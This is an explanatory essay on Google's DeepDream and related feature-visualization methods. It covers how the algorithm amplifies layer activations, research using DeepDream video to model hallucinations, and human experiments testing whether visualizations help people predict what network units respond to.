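Their example of such a fault is the dumbbell. One of their networks produced pictures of dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggest that the network may never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

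This is good evidence about the network, because it is hard to see where else the arms could have come from. The starting noise contained no arms, and a rule about neighbouring pixels cannot add them. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) reports that the Google researchers also used a statistical model of small patches from real images. That model might favour the colour of skin, but it would not put an arm on a dumbbell. This case is clearer than the lawn mower drawn on grass, where the image generator could have added the grass.

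The pictures do not show how much the network relies on the arm. It might still recognise a dumbbell lying on the floor with nobody near it. A researcher could test this with photographs of dumbbells without arms and of arms without dumbbells, but the post reports no such test.

### Amplifying whatever a layer detects

The post sums up DeepDream's instruction to the network as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!", with no target class. If a cloud looks a little like a bird, the program changes it to look more like one. The units that respond to birds then become more active and have more influence on the next change. This repeats until a detailed bird appears.

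In mathematical terms, if the chosen layer has activations a₁(x), a₂(x) and so on for an image x, the program tries to increase

L(x) = ½ Σ aᵢ(x)².

The derivative of ½aᵢ² with respect to aᵢ is aᵢ itself, so the derivatives of L with respect to the pixels are

∂L/∂x = Σ aᵢ(x) ∂aᵢ/∂x.

Each unit therefore influences the change in proportion to its current activation, so a unit with an activation of 0 has no influence.

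The released code is in a notebook called *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*. Caffe is the software that runs the network. The notebook describes the objective as the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared activations. But the code uses the activations as the derivatives of the objective, which is correct for half the sum of squares. The difference doesn't matter, because both quantities increase fastest in the same direction and the code rescales every step.

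With its standard settings, the program works as follows:

1. It makes three reduced copies of the picture, each smaller than the last by a factor of 1.4. A picture 1,024 pixels wide gives copies about 731, 522 and 373 pixels wide.
2. It takes the smallest copy and shifts it at random by up to 32 pixels in each direction. Pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite one.
3. It runs the network up to the chosen layer and computes the derivatives of L with respect to the pixels.
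4. It rescales these so that their average size is 1.5 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, adds them to the image, undoes the shift, and cuts off any values outside the scale.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, it subtracts the original small copy from the result, which leaves only the detail it has added. It enlarges this detail, adds it to the next larger copy of the picture, and starts again from step 2.

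The program works on copies of the picture at several sizes because a unit in a given layer responds to a patch with a fixed number of pixels. A patch 100 pixels wide covers more than a quarter of the width of the smallest copy, but only a tenth of the width of the full picture. The program can therefore draw large shapes first and fill them with finer ones later. It also reintroduces the original photograph at each new size, so the large structures of the scene keep influencing the result.

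### Two units in competition

A layer with two units and two input pixels shows how the program can turn a small difference into a large one. The units have weights (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), no biases, and the ReLU function. Each responds to one pixel being bright and the other dark. The example uses a step size of 1 and omits the rescaling in Google's code.

Suppose the starting image is (0.3, 0.2). The first unit's activation is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and the second's is −0.15 + 0.2 = 0.05. The change to the image is

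0.2 × (1, −0.5) + 0.05 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.175, −0.05).

| Step | Image | First unit | Second unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.475, 0.15 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.875, −0.05 | 0.9 | 0 |

The second unit becomes inactive after one step, although the objective rewards the activations of both. If the pixels are swapped, so that the image starts at (0.2, 0.3), the second unit stays active instead of the first. Even a tiny difference between the pixels can decide which unit stays active. From (0.201, 0.2), both activations rise for three steps, but the second then falls and reaches 0 at the sixth. From (0, 0), neither unit is active and nothing changes.

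Some of this is due to what the example leaves out. With a bias of 0.1, the first unit would be active even for (0, 0), and the program would start to draw its pattern on a blank image. A real network has such biases, so it may produce a dream from a plain grey picture. The example also lets a pixel go below 0, which Google's code would prevent. It has only one position, whereas in a photograph different units can dominate in different places, so one picture ends up with a bird in one corner and a dog in another.

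TensorFlow's *DeepDream*, a later tutorial for Google's machine-learning software, maximises the average activation instead of the squares, so all active units have equal influence. Starting from (0.3, 0.2), this would raise both activations by 0.125 at every step, and neither unit would shut off the other. The tutorial still produces dreamlike pictures, so they don't require this kind of competition. With either objective, though, an inactive unit has no influence, so the program has to build on something the layer already detects.

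### Strokes, dogs and buildings

The chosen layer largely determines how complex the added shapes are. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that lower layers tend to add strokes and simple ornaments, because their units respond to edges and their orientations. Higher layers add complex features or whole objects. *Feature Visualization* later described in more detail how features in the same kind of network progress from edges to textures, patterns and parts of objects.

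What the higher layers add depends on the training data. Google's best-known pictures are full of animals because, Mordvintsev and colleagues explain, the network had been trained mostly on images of animals. Mordvintsev told Bailey that dogs are so common because the network had been trained on ImageNet, where 120 of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds. To tell so many similar breeds apart, a network presumably needs many units for the details of dogs' faces and fur.

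The two-unit example shows why this matters if the layer has four identical copies of the first unit and one of the second. At (0.2, 0.3), each copy has an activation of only 0.05, compared with 0.2 for the second unit, which won from this start when there was one of each. But the four copies all change the image in the same direction, so each copy's activation goes from 0.05 to 0.1, 0.35 and then 1.94, while the second unit's goes from 0.2 to 0.25, 0.16 and then 0. Similarly, a network with many units for dogs could draw a dog where the photograph looked slightly more like something else.

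Changing the training data changes the subject matter of the images. A network trained on Places, MIT's collection of scene photographs, tends to produce architecture and landscapes instead of dogs and birds. The artist Mario Klingemann told Bailey that he trained a network on album covers, including a category called "skull", and that it tended to turn any face into a skull. The algorithm was the same in these cases, so they are good evidence that the dogs come from ImageNet rather than the program.

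### What the photograph contributes

Google's researchers wrote that the results vary with the kind of starting image, because the features it contains "bias the network towards certain interpretations". Horizons tend to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turn into buildings, and birds and insects appear in pictures of leaves.

These examples suggest that the photograph mostly selects among things the network has already learned to detect. The photograph shows only a horizontal line with sky above. The network adds the pagoda, while the line determines where it goes and makes a pagoda more likely than an insect. The picture depends on both, so it would be a mistake to ask what percentage comes from each.

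The notebook also lets the user make the suggestion deliberately by supplying a second picture, called a guide, such as a photograph of flowers. For every position in the image, the program finds the position in the guide whose activations match best, and changes the image towards those activations. The network and the starting picture stay the same, but the details now resemble the guide. According to the notebook, this changes the style of the images "without using a different training set". Someone who saw only the finished picture could wrongly conclude that the network tends to produce flowers without a guide.

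The program can also draw features that the network had not detected in the photograph. In an example from *Feature Accentuation* (2024), it starts from a photograph of an iguana and increases the score for "school bus". The photograph is among the images that count against this class, but the program still draws features of a bus on it, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had found something bus-like in the iguana. Conversely, a photograph would not change at all if it already excited the target as much as any similar image could. The amount of change is therefore a poor guide to what the network detected.

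This happens because a class score still has derivatives when it is negative, so the program can raise it from any starting point. DeepDream is partly protected because its inactive units have no influence, but a unit that detects nothing in the original image can become active as the image changes. Suppose the two-unit layer had a third unit with weights (1, 0) and a bias of −0.5. It would be inactive for the starting image (0.3, 0.2) and after the first step. After the second step, the first pixel would be 0.875, so the third unit's activation would be 0.375, and it would help shape the image from then on.

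To reduce such errors, *Feature Accentuation* adds a penalty for changing the activations of an early or middle layer. It also separately estimates which parts of the original photograph affected the target, and shows the changes only there. Dreamlike shapes appear all over the picture without the penalty, and if the penalty applies to differences between pixels instead of activations, the changes are too slight for people to notice.

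### Are pictures grown from noise purely the network's?

Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested a way to remove the photograph's influence. They applied the program repeatedly to its own output, enlarging the picture slightly after each round, and found that they could even start with random noise. They wrote that the result then becomes "purely the result of the neural network". The pictures they showed came from the network trained on Places and were full of buildings.

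The notebook similarly says that when the process starts from a photograph of the sky, the original image becomes irrelevant after a while. The enlargement explains much of this, because each round keeps only the central 95 per cent of the picture's width and height. By the thirtieth frame, only the middle 23 per cent of the original width remains, and by the hundredth only about 0.6 per cent, or six pixels out of 1,024. The original could still have an indirect influence, because the early rounds determined what the program drew in the middle and the later rounds built on that.

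Noise is not a neutral starting point either. One sample may look slightly more like an arch in some place, and another more like a window. The program amplifies these small differences, as it does in the two-unit example when the pixels differ by a thousandth. The program's design also affects the image. *Feature Visualization* lists the random shifts and the use of several sizes among the techniques researchers have introduced to constrain such images, and the repeated enlargement helps to produce scenes within scenes. People also chose the layer, the training data and the pictures to publish.

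The claim is right about the subject matter, since noise contains no buildings and shifting or enlarging an image cannot create one, but it is wrong about which buildings appear, where they are, and how the picture is composed.

How much the particular starting noise matters depends on the objective. Erhan and colleagues found in 2009 that when they maximised a single unit from several random starting images, they usually got the same picture. Nguyen and colleagues confirm in their survey that different random starts often lead to similar results. This may not carry over to DeepDream, whose objective includes every unit in a layer. In the two-unit example, maximising only the first unit makes the first pixel brighter and the second darker from any start at which that unit is active. DeepDream's objective has two possible outcomes in the same example, and the start determines which one occurs.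 A real layer has far more units, so it probably has far more possible outcomes.

Even for a single unit, a structured starting image can make a large difference to the final image. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) took about 1,300 training photographs for each class and sorted them into ten groups by the activations they produced late in the network. They averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each group and used the blurred result as a starting image. For the "bell pepper" unit, different starting images led to a single red pepper, several red ones, yellow ones, or green ones on the plant. For "movie theater", some led to rows of seats and others to the front of the building by day or night.

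These pictures are evidence that one unit responds to very different things, since the unit and the method were always the same. But the starting image also influenced what was drawn. For "grocery store", some of the finished pictures resembled rows of fruit, and the network classified them more confidently as custard apples or figs than as a grocery store. The researchers took this as a sign that the class is varied, because many of its training photographs do show rows of produce. That may be true, but the higher confidence for fruit also means that the starting image and the priors kept the picture from becoming one that the network would classify as a typical grocery store.

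### Is a method that needs suggestion worth anything?

The objection to DeepDream is that the starting picture suggests the result. If a cloud looks like a bird, DeepDream turns it into a bird, as anyone might have predicted. Starting from noise does not produce a recognisable banana unless the researcher adds a prior, and then some of the picture's structure comes from the prior. A recognisable picture therefore always depends on something besides the network, and may show little about the network.

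The objection is strongest against a single picture. If we see only one cloud turned into a bird, we can't tell whether the network would have drawn birds on anything, or whether almost any network would have drawn one on that cloud. But a researcher can change the starting picture or the network, one at a time, and compare the results.

One possibility is to use many starting images. In the two-unit example, suppose both pixels start at random values between 0 and 1. The first unit wins if the first pixel is brighter and the second wins if the second is, so each wins about half the time. A single run would show only one of the two patterns, but a few dozen would almost certainly reveal both. No run would end with two equally bright pixels unless it started from an exact tie. The weights determine which outcomes are possible, and the starting image selects among them. The notebook similarly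 notes that some patterns appear more often than others in the repeated process, which suggests "basins of attraction", or sets of starting points that lead to similar results.

If horizons regularly become towers and leaves become insects across many different photographs, the network has learned to treat certain simple shapes as partial evidence for certain objects. A person might not have guessed these associations from the list of categories. But Mordvintsev and colleagues gave only a few examples and no counts. Establishing the pattern for horizons would require processing a large set of photographs and comparing how often towers appeared in those with and without a horizon.

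Comparing layers avoids much of the difficulty caused by the starting picture. If one layer produces strokes and another produces animal faces from the same photograph, with the same program and number of steps, the photograph cannot explain the difference. Networks can be compared in the same way. An untrained network would be a useful control, because any shapes it also produced could not be due to learning. The evidence from networks that share people's difficulty with upside-down faces also comes from comparison.

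Starting from a photograph may help to show what a unit does under ordinary conditions, provided that the program does not move too far from it. *Feature Accentuation* measured how closely a picture's activations throughout the network correlate with those of natural photographs of the same class. Pictures grown from noise scored poorly, which suggests that they excite the final unit by an unusual route. Pictures that started from a photograph, with a moderate penalty for moving away from it, had a higher average correlation with the natural photographs than the photographs had with one another. Without the penalty, as in DeepDream, the pictures became less natural by this measure.

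These replies show that a method that depends on suggestion can be informative, but they support only fairly modest conclusions. Repeated runs can show some of the things a layer detects and roughly how complex they are. Google's researchers claimed little more than this for DeepDream, saying it gives "a qualitative sense of the level of abstraction" that a layer has reached. Later, in *Feature Visualization*, Olah and Mordvintsev recommended DeepDream's objective for studying a layer as a whole, not individual features. A dream does not show which of the detected features the network uses to reach a decision, or how it combines them. Mordvintsev told Bailey that even after three years of research he could not say he understood how it worked.

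### What the viewer adds

People readily see faces and animals in random shapes, a tendency called pareidolia. Mordvintsev and colleagues compared their program to children finding figures in the clouds, and in TensorFlow's description it "over-interprets" a picture. A person looking at the finished image does the same, so the picture may be interpreted twice, first by the program and then by the viewer.

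The June post named some of the creatures in a processed picture of clouds, such as "Pig-Snail", "Camel-Bird" and "Dog-Fish". People chose these names, and the post does not report which units were active in those places. A viewer who sees a dog-fish is probably combining the output of separate units for fur, eyes and fins that were active near one another, so the network need not have a unit for such an animal. The post calls the results a remix of learned features.

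Viewers can easily spot an eye in a picture but may overlook a faint texture that has a larger effect on the network. People also probably share the pictures with the clearest figures, which would make a layer seem to detect more animals and fewer textures than it does.

A researcher can partly correct for this by computing which units are active at each place in the finished picture, or by asking people to describe it without telling them which layer or class it came from. Fel and colleagues gave their pictures to other networks, which removes the human viewer from the test. But the pictures are meant to inform people, so other experiments have measured whether they help people predict what a unit will respond to.

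## Dreaming images as a model of hallucination

When DeepDream turns a cloud into a bird, the result resembles *pareidolia*, people's tendency to see faces and animals in random shapes. A *hallucination*, by contrast, is a perception without the sensory stimulation that would normally cause it, such as seeing a person in an empty room. The boundary between the two is not sharp. For example, in *Modelling phenomenological differences in aetiologically distinct visual hallucinations using deep neural networks*, Suzuki, Seth and Schwartzman (2024) interviewed a person with Parkinson's disease who had once seen their slippers turn into rats and run across the bathroom floor.

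Some researchers use DeepDream as a model of hallucination. They want its images to help explain why people see things that are not there, as well as to show what a network detects.

### Expectation as the link

The argument starts from predictive processing, a theory on which perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory input. The brain reaches this guess by combining the input with what it expects, and gives more weight to whichever seems more reliable. In the simplest case, if the input suggests a value s and expectation suggests a value m, the best guess is

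(w₁s + w₂m) / (w₁ + w₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of input and expectation.

Suppose someone sees a dim shape in a bedroom and judges it on a scale from 0 (plainly a coat) to 10 (plainly a person). The light reaching the eye suggests 2, but the viewer is afraid of burglars and expects 8. If the viewer weights the two equally, the guess is 5. If expectation gets four times the weight, the guess is 6.8, and the coat starts to look like a person. On this view, people hallucinate when expectation far outweighs the input.

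Suzuki, Roseboom and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep-Dream Virtual Reality Platform for Studying Altered Perceptual Phenomenology*, compare DeepDream to this kind of imbalance. Training gives a network something like expectations about what pictures contain, and DeepDream imposes them on a photograph. They call this a "strong perceptual prior". Here, "prior" means a viewer's expectation, not a constraint that keeps a synthesised image natural.

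The patterns from a network's low layers resemble the simple, geometric hallucinations common with psychedelic drugs, and the animals and objects from its high layers resemble complex hallucinations. A drug or disease might therefore cause one kind or the other depending on which stage of visual processing it affects.

Suzuki and colleagues say the parallel is functional "though not computational". Other researchers are less careful. *A predictive coding approach to psychedelic virtual-induced hallucinations and creative cognition* (2023) describes DeepDream's pictures as the result of interpreting and predicting the external world. *Virtual reality and psychedelics* (2025) discusses DeepDream video as a possible treatment for alcohol use disorder and calls the simulation "biologically plausible", a phrase the 2017 paper also uses.

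### The Hallucination Machine

To find out how such pictures affect people, Suzuki and colleagues built a system they called the Hallucination Machine. They filmed their university campus with a panoramic camera and ran DeepDream on every frame, carrying part of the pattern over from one frame to the next so that the shapes stayed fairly constant. Viewers watched the result in a virtual-reality headset and could look around by turning their heads.

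In the first experiment, 12 people watched both the processed video and the original, and answered 17 questions about each. The researchers found evidence of a difference on ten questions, including how strange and vivid the experience was and whether it contained patterns. This is unsurprising, because the processed video is full of strange patterns. The only control was the unaltered video, so the experiment cannot show whether a different kind of distortion would have had the same effect.

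The researchers also compared the ratings with those from an earlier study, in which 15 people had received psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. They used Bayes factors, which divide the probability of the data if there is a difference by the probability of the data if there is none. They counted a factor above 3 as evidence of a difference and a factor below 1/3 as evidence of no difference. Of the 14 questions they could compare, only overall intensity had a factor above 3. The other 13 had factors between 1/3 and 3, so they were inconclusive.

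Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the two experiences were broadly similar, but the data were inconclusive for nearly all the questions. With such small groups, even large differences could go undetected. The estimated differences for patterns and strangeness were both above 0.9 standard deviations, yet neither counted as evidence of a difference.

The second experiment had a clearer result. Psychedelic drugs often distort the sense of time, so the researchers asked 22 other people to hold down a mouse button for one, two or four seconds, depending on the pitch of a tone, while they watched one of the videos. After excluding one participant, they found average intervals of 1.75, 2.41 and 4.38 seconds, and the type of video made no difference. The Bayes factor was 0.19, which means the data were about five times as probable if the type of video had no effect as if it had one. Participants'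 ratings of how long the videos lasted and how fast time passed did not differ either.

This suggests that strange visual experience alone is not enough to distort the sense of time, and that psychedelics may do so through their other effects on the body and brain. A drug study would have difficulty showing this, because a drug produces all its effects together. But the finding does not depend on any likeness between DeepDream and the brain, because any video that looked enough like a psychedelic experience would have worked.

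### Watching a hallucination and having one

Earlier studies had found that electrical signals recorded from the scalp become less regular under psychedelics. In *Increased Entropic Brain Dynamics during DeepDream-Induced Altered Perceptual Phenomenology*, Greco, Gallitto and colleagues (2021) looked for a similar effect by recording these signals from 20 people during a two-minute film clip and then during its DeepDream version.

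Their main measure, permutation entropy, depends on the order of successive values in the signal. In its simplest form, it classifies each pair of neighbouring values as a rise or a fall and computes

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the proportion of rises. A signal that only rises has an entropy of 0, one with 90 per cent rises has 0.47, and one with equal numbers of rises and falls has 1. Greco and colleagues used runs of five values, which can occur in 120 different orders, and gave larger swings more weight.

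Entropy at the front of the head was higher during the DeepDream clip, and there were more connections between signals in the gamma band, from 25 to 45 cycles a second. But a version of Lempel–Ziv complexity, another common measure of irregularity, was almost identical for the two clips. The researchers always showed the DeepDream clip second, because a pilot had suggested that it was intense enough that it might affect how people watched the original. That was a reasonable worry, but some of the change may have come from having already watched one clip.

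In *Beyond the reducing valve*, Suzuki (2026) takes the raised entropy as a sign of closeness to the psychedelic state. This inference has the same weakness as inferring a shared mechanism from matching output, because many other things, such as a more cluttered picture, could also make the signals less regular.

Studies of behaviour have had mixed results. *Simulated visual hallucinations in virtual reality enhance cognitive flexibility* (2022) reports that after DeepDream video people moved a computer mouse along more winding paths and took longer to choose, but did not perform better. The paper speculates that more chaotic brain activity caused this. *Cyberdelics* (2025) reports that people suggested uses further in meaning from an object after watching a hallucination-like version of a relaxing virtual-reality video than after the relaxing version, which the paper treats as a sign of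 more flexible thinking. An earlier study found no effect of DeepDream on language processing. *Cyberdelics* attributes the discrepancy to different instructions, but confirming this would require an experiment that varied them.

Even if these effects are real, they are effects of watching a strange video. DeepDream alters the video, and the viewer correctly sees what is on the screen. A psychedelic instead changes how a person processes an unaltered scene.

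*Mapping of Subjective Accounts into Interpreted Clusters (MOSAIC)* (2026) analysed reports from the Dreamachine, an installation that uses flickering light, and found that simple hallucinations, which include geometric forms and vivid colours, were common. The light contains no shapes, so the visual system must supply them. DeepDream video cannot show how the visual system does this, because the network has already put the shapes into the picture.

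### Imitating different kinds of hallucination

The video can still illustrate what a hallucination looks like, and people who have had hallucinations can judge how accurate it is. In their 2024 study, Suzuki and colleagues varied the method to imitate hallucinations caused by degenerative brain disease (Parkinson's disease and Lewy body dementia), by Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people who have lost much of their sight see things that aren't there, and by psychedelic drugs. Earlier reports suggested that hallucinations from brain disease and Charles Bonnet syndrome usually look real and appear spontaneously, while complex psychedelic hallucinations seemed less realistic and more likely to develop from something in view.

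The researchers added the trained image generator that Nguyen and colleagues had used in 2016 to make realistic images, and left it out for psychedelic hallucinations. They maximised the activation of a unit chosen in advance to make images independent of the scene, and used DeepDream's objective to make images that depended on it. Choosing a high layer gave complex images, and choosing a low layer gave simple ones.

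They then interviewed 22 patients, 17 of whom could compare the images with their own hallucinations. They also analysed an online survey of 77 people who had taken a psychedelic in the previous year. The researchers had planned to recruit 200, so they treat the survey as exploratory.

| Setting | What it represents | What people chose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image generator on or off | Realism | Patients chose only images made with it, and drug users mostly chose images made without it. |
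| Number of steps | Intensity | Drug users who reported more potent experiences tended to prefer more steps (correlations of 0.33 for complex images and 0.31 for simple ones). |
| How the program picks the target units | Dependence on the scene | The two versions in the survey analysis did not differ significantly. |
| High or low layer | Complexity | Nobody had to choose between them, because simple and complex images appeared separately. |

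Switching the generator on or off therefore changed people's choices in the predicted direction. But for complex hallucinations, most patients picked either the original photograph or an image the program had barely altered. Among those with Parkinson's disease or Lewy body dementia, the average choice was only three steps from the original. This confirms what most of them had already said in the interviews, that their hallucinations look real, but an ordinary photograph would have matched about as well. The images also differed in subject from what patients saw. About nine in ten had hallucinated adults, while the researchers had aimed the realistic images at flowers, birds, mushrooms, lamps and volcanoes.

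The assumption about the scene had less support. Drug users rated their hallucinations from 1 (completely dependent on what was in view) to 5 (completely independent). Simple hallucinations averaged 2.3, on the dependent side as expected, but complex ones averaged 3.16, slightly towards independence. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that higher doses may produce more independent hallucinations. For complex images, their survey analysis compared only a unit chosen in advance with the single unit that the photograph activated most. DeepDream's own objective seems not to have been included, so the survey provides little evidence about whether DeepDream captures psychedelic experience.

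Suzuki and colleagues say they did not design the simulations to correspond directly to what goes wrong in the brain in each condition. This caveat fits their evidence, which concerns how the images look.

### Does the brain do anything similar?

DeepDream uses gradient ascent to change the pixels of a picture. The brain cannot change the light that reaches the eye, so at most it could change its own activity in a similar way. The network in these studies sends activation only forwards, while the human visual system also has many backward connections. In DeepDream, only the derivatives computed by backpropagation travel backwards.

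Suzuki cites research showing that local learning rules, which use only information available at each connection, can approximate backpropagation. This makes it more plausible that a brain could compute such derivatives, but it doesn't show that the brain uses them to alter what a person sees.

DeepDream also differs mathematically from the bedroom example, where the guess settles at 6.8 however long the viewer looks, because the input always pulls it back. DeepDream's objective does not reward staying close to the photograph. In 2024, Suzuki and colleagues found that without the image generator their pictures never settled, and became less realistic as the number of steps increased.

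A more serious problem is that the researchers have matched DeepDream to opposite theories. They used it in 2017 to model expectations that are too strong, and in 2024 to model expectations that are too weak. The 2024 interpretation fits a theory called REBUS, which holds that psychedelics relax high-level expectations and so give lower-level signals more influence. The researchers reasoned that DeepDream imposes less than a single unit chosen in advance would, because it spreads its effect over many units that the photograph activates. Suzuki's 2026 paper links DeepDream to relaxed expectations in one place and strong ones in another.

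Both could be true at different levels of the visual system. But the likeness to DeepDream supports neither theory unless a researcher specifies beforehand which expectations should be strong and which should be weak.

Other models produce similar distortions in different ways. *Modeling the hallucinatory effects of classical psychedelics* (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits and then shifted their activity from a waking state towards a dream-like one. At first the networks added strokes to the input digit. At the extreme, their activity was unrelated to that digit but still looked like handwriting. Suzuki also mentions a mathematical model from 2001 that derives the common geometric hallucinations from the structure of the visual area V1, without any trained network. So even when a model's picture resembles a hallucination, we cannot infer from it which process produced the hallucination.

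### Predictions that could fail

Suzuki proposes an experiment in which people see images made with different numbers of steps and judge whether each is real or generated. He makes three predictions:

1. People will accept images made with the generator as real after fewer steps.
2. Their judgements will change more gradually with the number of steps when the program targets a high layer.
3. People with vivid mental imagery will accept more generated images as real.

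He says that if all three predictions fail, his framework will no longer be useful for prediction. The first could hardly fail, since the generator is designed to make images realistic. The third is about the viewers and might hold whatever program made the images. The second is riskier, because it depends on how the network's layers differ.

Suzuki describes the networks in this experiment as "stimulus generation devices", not models of how participants decide. He adds that the predictions can be tested even if the brain is not organised like his framework. For the same reason, confirming the predictions would not show that the brain is organised that way.

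A more direct test would keep the scene the same and study people who are hallucinating. DeepDream predicts where in a given photograph a shape will grow and what it will grow from. Researchers could ask people under a psychedelic to mark where they see things in that photograph, then check whether the marks match DeepDream's output better than a rival model's.

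## Whether the pictures tell people what a unit does

A picture of what a unit responds to should help people predict how the unit will respond to other images. Researchers have tested this by asking people to make such predictions with and without the pictures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on explaining networks, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation),

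where P is a probability and the words after the bar give the condition. If people are right 80 per cent of the time with a picture and 60 per cent without it, the picture is worth 20 percentage points. The second term is easy to overlook, but it can be well above chance, because people can sometimes guess how a unit will respond from the test images alone.

### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran what they believe was the first such test on units in the middle of a network. They studied channels of GoogLeNet, a convolutional neural network (CNN). In the standard version of the task, a participant saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it least. These reference images were either synthetic images made with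 Olah and colleagues' method or photographs from ImageNet. The participant then had to choose which of two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, activated it more, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

The ten people in the first experiment chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images, 92 per cent with photographs and close to 50 per cent with no reference images. The synthetic images therefore helped a lot, but the photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline, helped more. People also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and felt more certain. In a second experiment, with 23 people, accuracy was nearly the same with photographs, at 91 per cent, but only 72 per cent with synthetic images.

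Lack of expertise did not explain the gap, because people who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who did not. The choice of channels did not explain it either, because photographs also helped more for channels that had been chosen as especially easy to interpret.

The test might seem to favour photographs, since the images people had to judge were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the pictures are meant to explain how units behave on natural images. This is a good answer for anyone who wants to know what a network does with photographs, but it leaves open whether synthetic images would be a better guide to unusual inputs, such as the static that can strongly excite a classifier.

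The scores are also close to the best people could achieve, because the researchers designed the task to be easy. They took the two photographs from opposite extremes of a channel's range, while most photographs fall in between. Even so, the researchers said they were often surprised that participants had answered correctly, and did not know how the participants had done it.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a picture

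According to Olah and colleagues, synthetic images isolate the cause of an activation better than photographs do. A photograph of a dog that excites a unit does not show whether the unit responds to the eye or the whole face. If a synthetic image shows only an eye, a viewer should know that covering the dog's eye will reduce the activation.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square covering part of it. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. The whole study recruited 323 participants online and ran over 12,000 trials, and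 the main results use 7,350 of those trials.

Each online participant saw either one kind of reference image throughout or no reference images. The kinds were synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, and photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch.

| What people saw or did | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66–67% |
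| No reference images | 60% |
| Simple rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Simple rule: cover the less varied area | 63% |

The synthetic images therefore raised scores by about 7 points, and the other kinds of reference image helped about as much. The two simple rules, which use no information about the unit, did nearly as well. Under the second rule, for example, a person would choose the copy in which the square covered blue sky, because sky is unlikely to matter much to any unit.

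Participants did not seem careless. They took longer when they had reference images to study, and two of the researchers, who did the task themselves, scored only 1 to 6 points higher. Part of the difficulty came from the images, since people tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. They also did well on a few units, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black. The experiment found no sign of the advantage that people had claimed for synthetic images, but it does not rule out a causal advantage in finer tests, because a square of fixed size may be too crude to separate an eye from the fur around it.

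### Do more realistic pictures help?

Both experiments used the method that Olah and colleagues published in 2017. MACO, which fixes the strength of each wave in the image, produces pictures that other networks recognise more often. Fel and colleagues tested whether it also helps people. They recruited 191 participants and analysed the answers of 174, excluding those who scored significantly below chance. Participants saw MACO pictures, pictures made with the older method, or none, and again chose between two partly covered copies of a photograph.

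In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed the squares as in the 2021 study, and people who saw no reference pictures were right 83 per cent of the time. One square often covered only background, which made the answer obvious. For the main experiment, the researchers moved that square onto a different object or another part of the same one.

They report the benefits as differences in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of being right to the probability of being wrong. Compared with no pictures, MACO pictures raised the log-odds by 0.92, or by 0.69 when a mask faded out the less important parts. If people without pictures were right 60 per cent of the time, these increases would take them to about 79 and 75 per cent. The older pictures' estimated benefit of 0.26 was not significant. It would take people from 60 to 66 per cent, which is compatible with the small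 benefit that the 2021 study found.

This is good evidence that MACO improves on the older method, but it does not show that MACO pictures are better than photographs, because no group saw photographs. All the units were output units, which stand for classes such as "broccoli" and "peacock". Once a participant recognised broccoli in the picture, the task was mostly to choose the copy in which the broccoli was still visible. A unit in the middle of a network may respond to something that has no name, and a more realistic picture might help less with such a unit.

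### Newer and larger networks

A picture might be uninformative because of the unit rather than the method. If a unit responds to a confusing mixture of things, no picture of it will be easy to understand. Units in larger networks might be easier to understand, because with more units, each one has to serve fewer purposes. Networks trained on more data also make errors that are more like people's, which might mean that they rely on features people recognise.

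Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, looked for such an effect in nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million. They used the earlier task of choosing between two photographs and collected over 130,000 answers about 767 units from more than 1,900 people.

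With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. Photographs also helped more than synthetic images in every network where the researchers compared the two. The researchers had expected synthetic images to work better for a network trained to resist adversarial images, because such a network should respond less readily to meaningless patterns. Synthetic images helped more for this network than for its ordinary version, but photographs still helped far more.

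A score of 80 per cent may make all nine networks seem easier to interpret than they are. When the researchers replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones that produced less extreme activations, people's scores fell sharply. A person may therefore be able to tell the photographs that activate a unit most from those that activate it least, without being able to say much about the rest.

### Getting the answer by elimination

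People can choose correctly in this task without knowing what the unit detects. Suppose the nine photographs that least activate a unit all show corn, and so does one of the two test photographs. The other test photograph is probably the right answer.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for two of the nine networks. They kept the least activating photographs but replaced the most activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking (number 25,000 out of 50,000). The replacements carry almost no information about what the unit detects, so people who relied on them should have scored 50 per cent. The 62 people tested on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, scored 60.0 per cent, and the 46 tested on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, scored 53.6 per cent.

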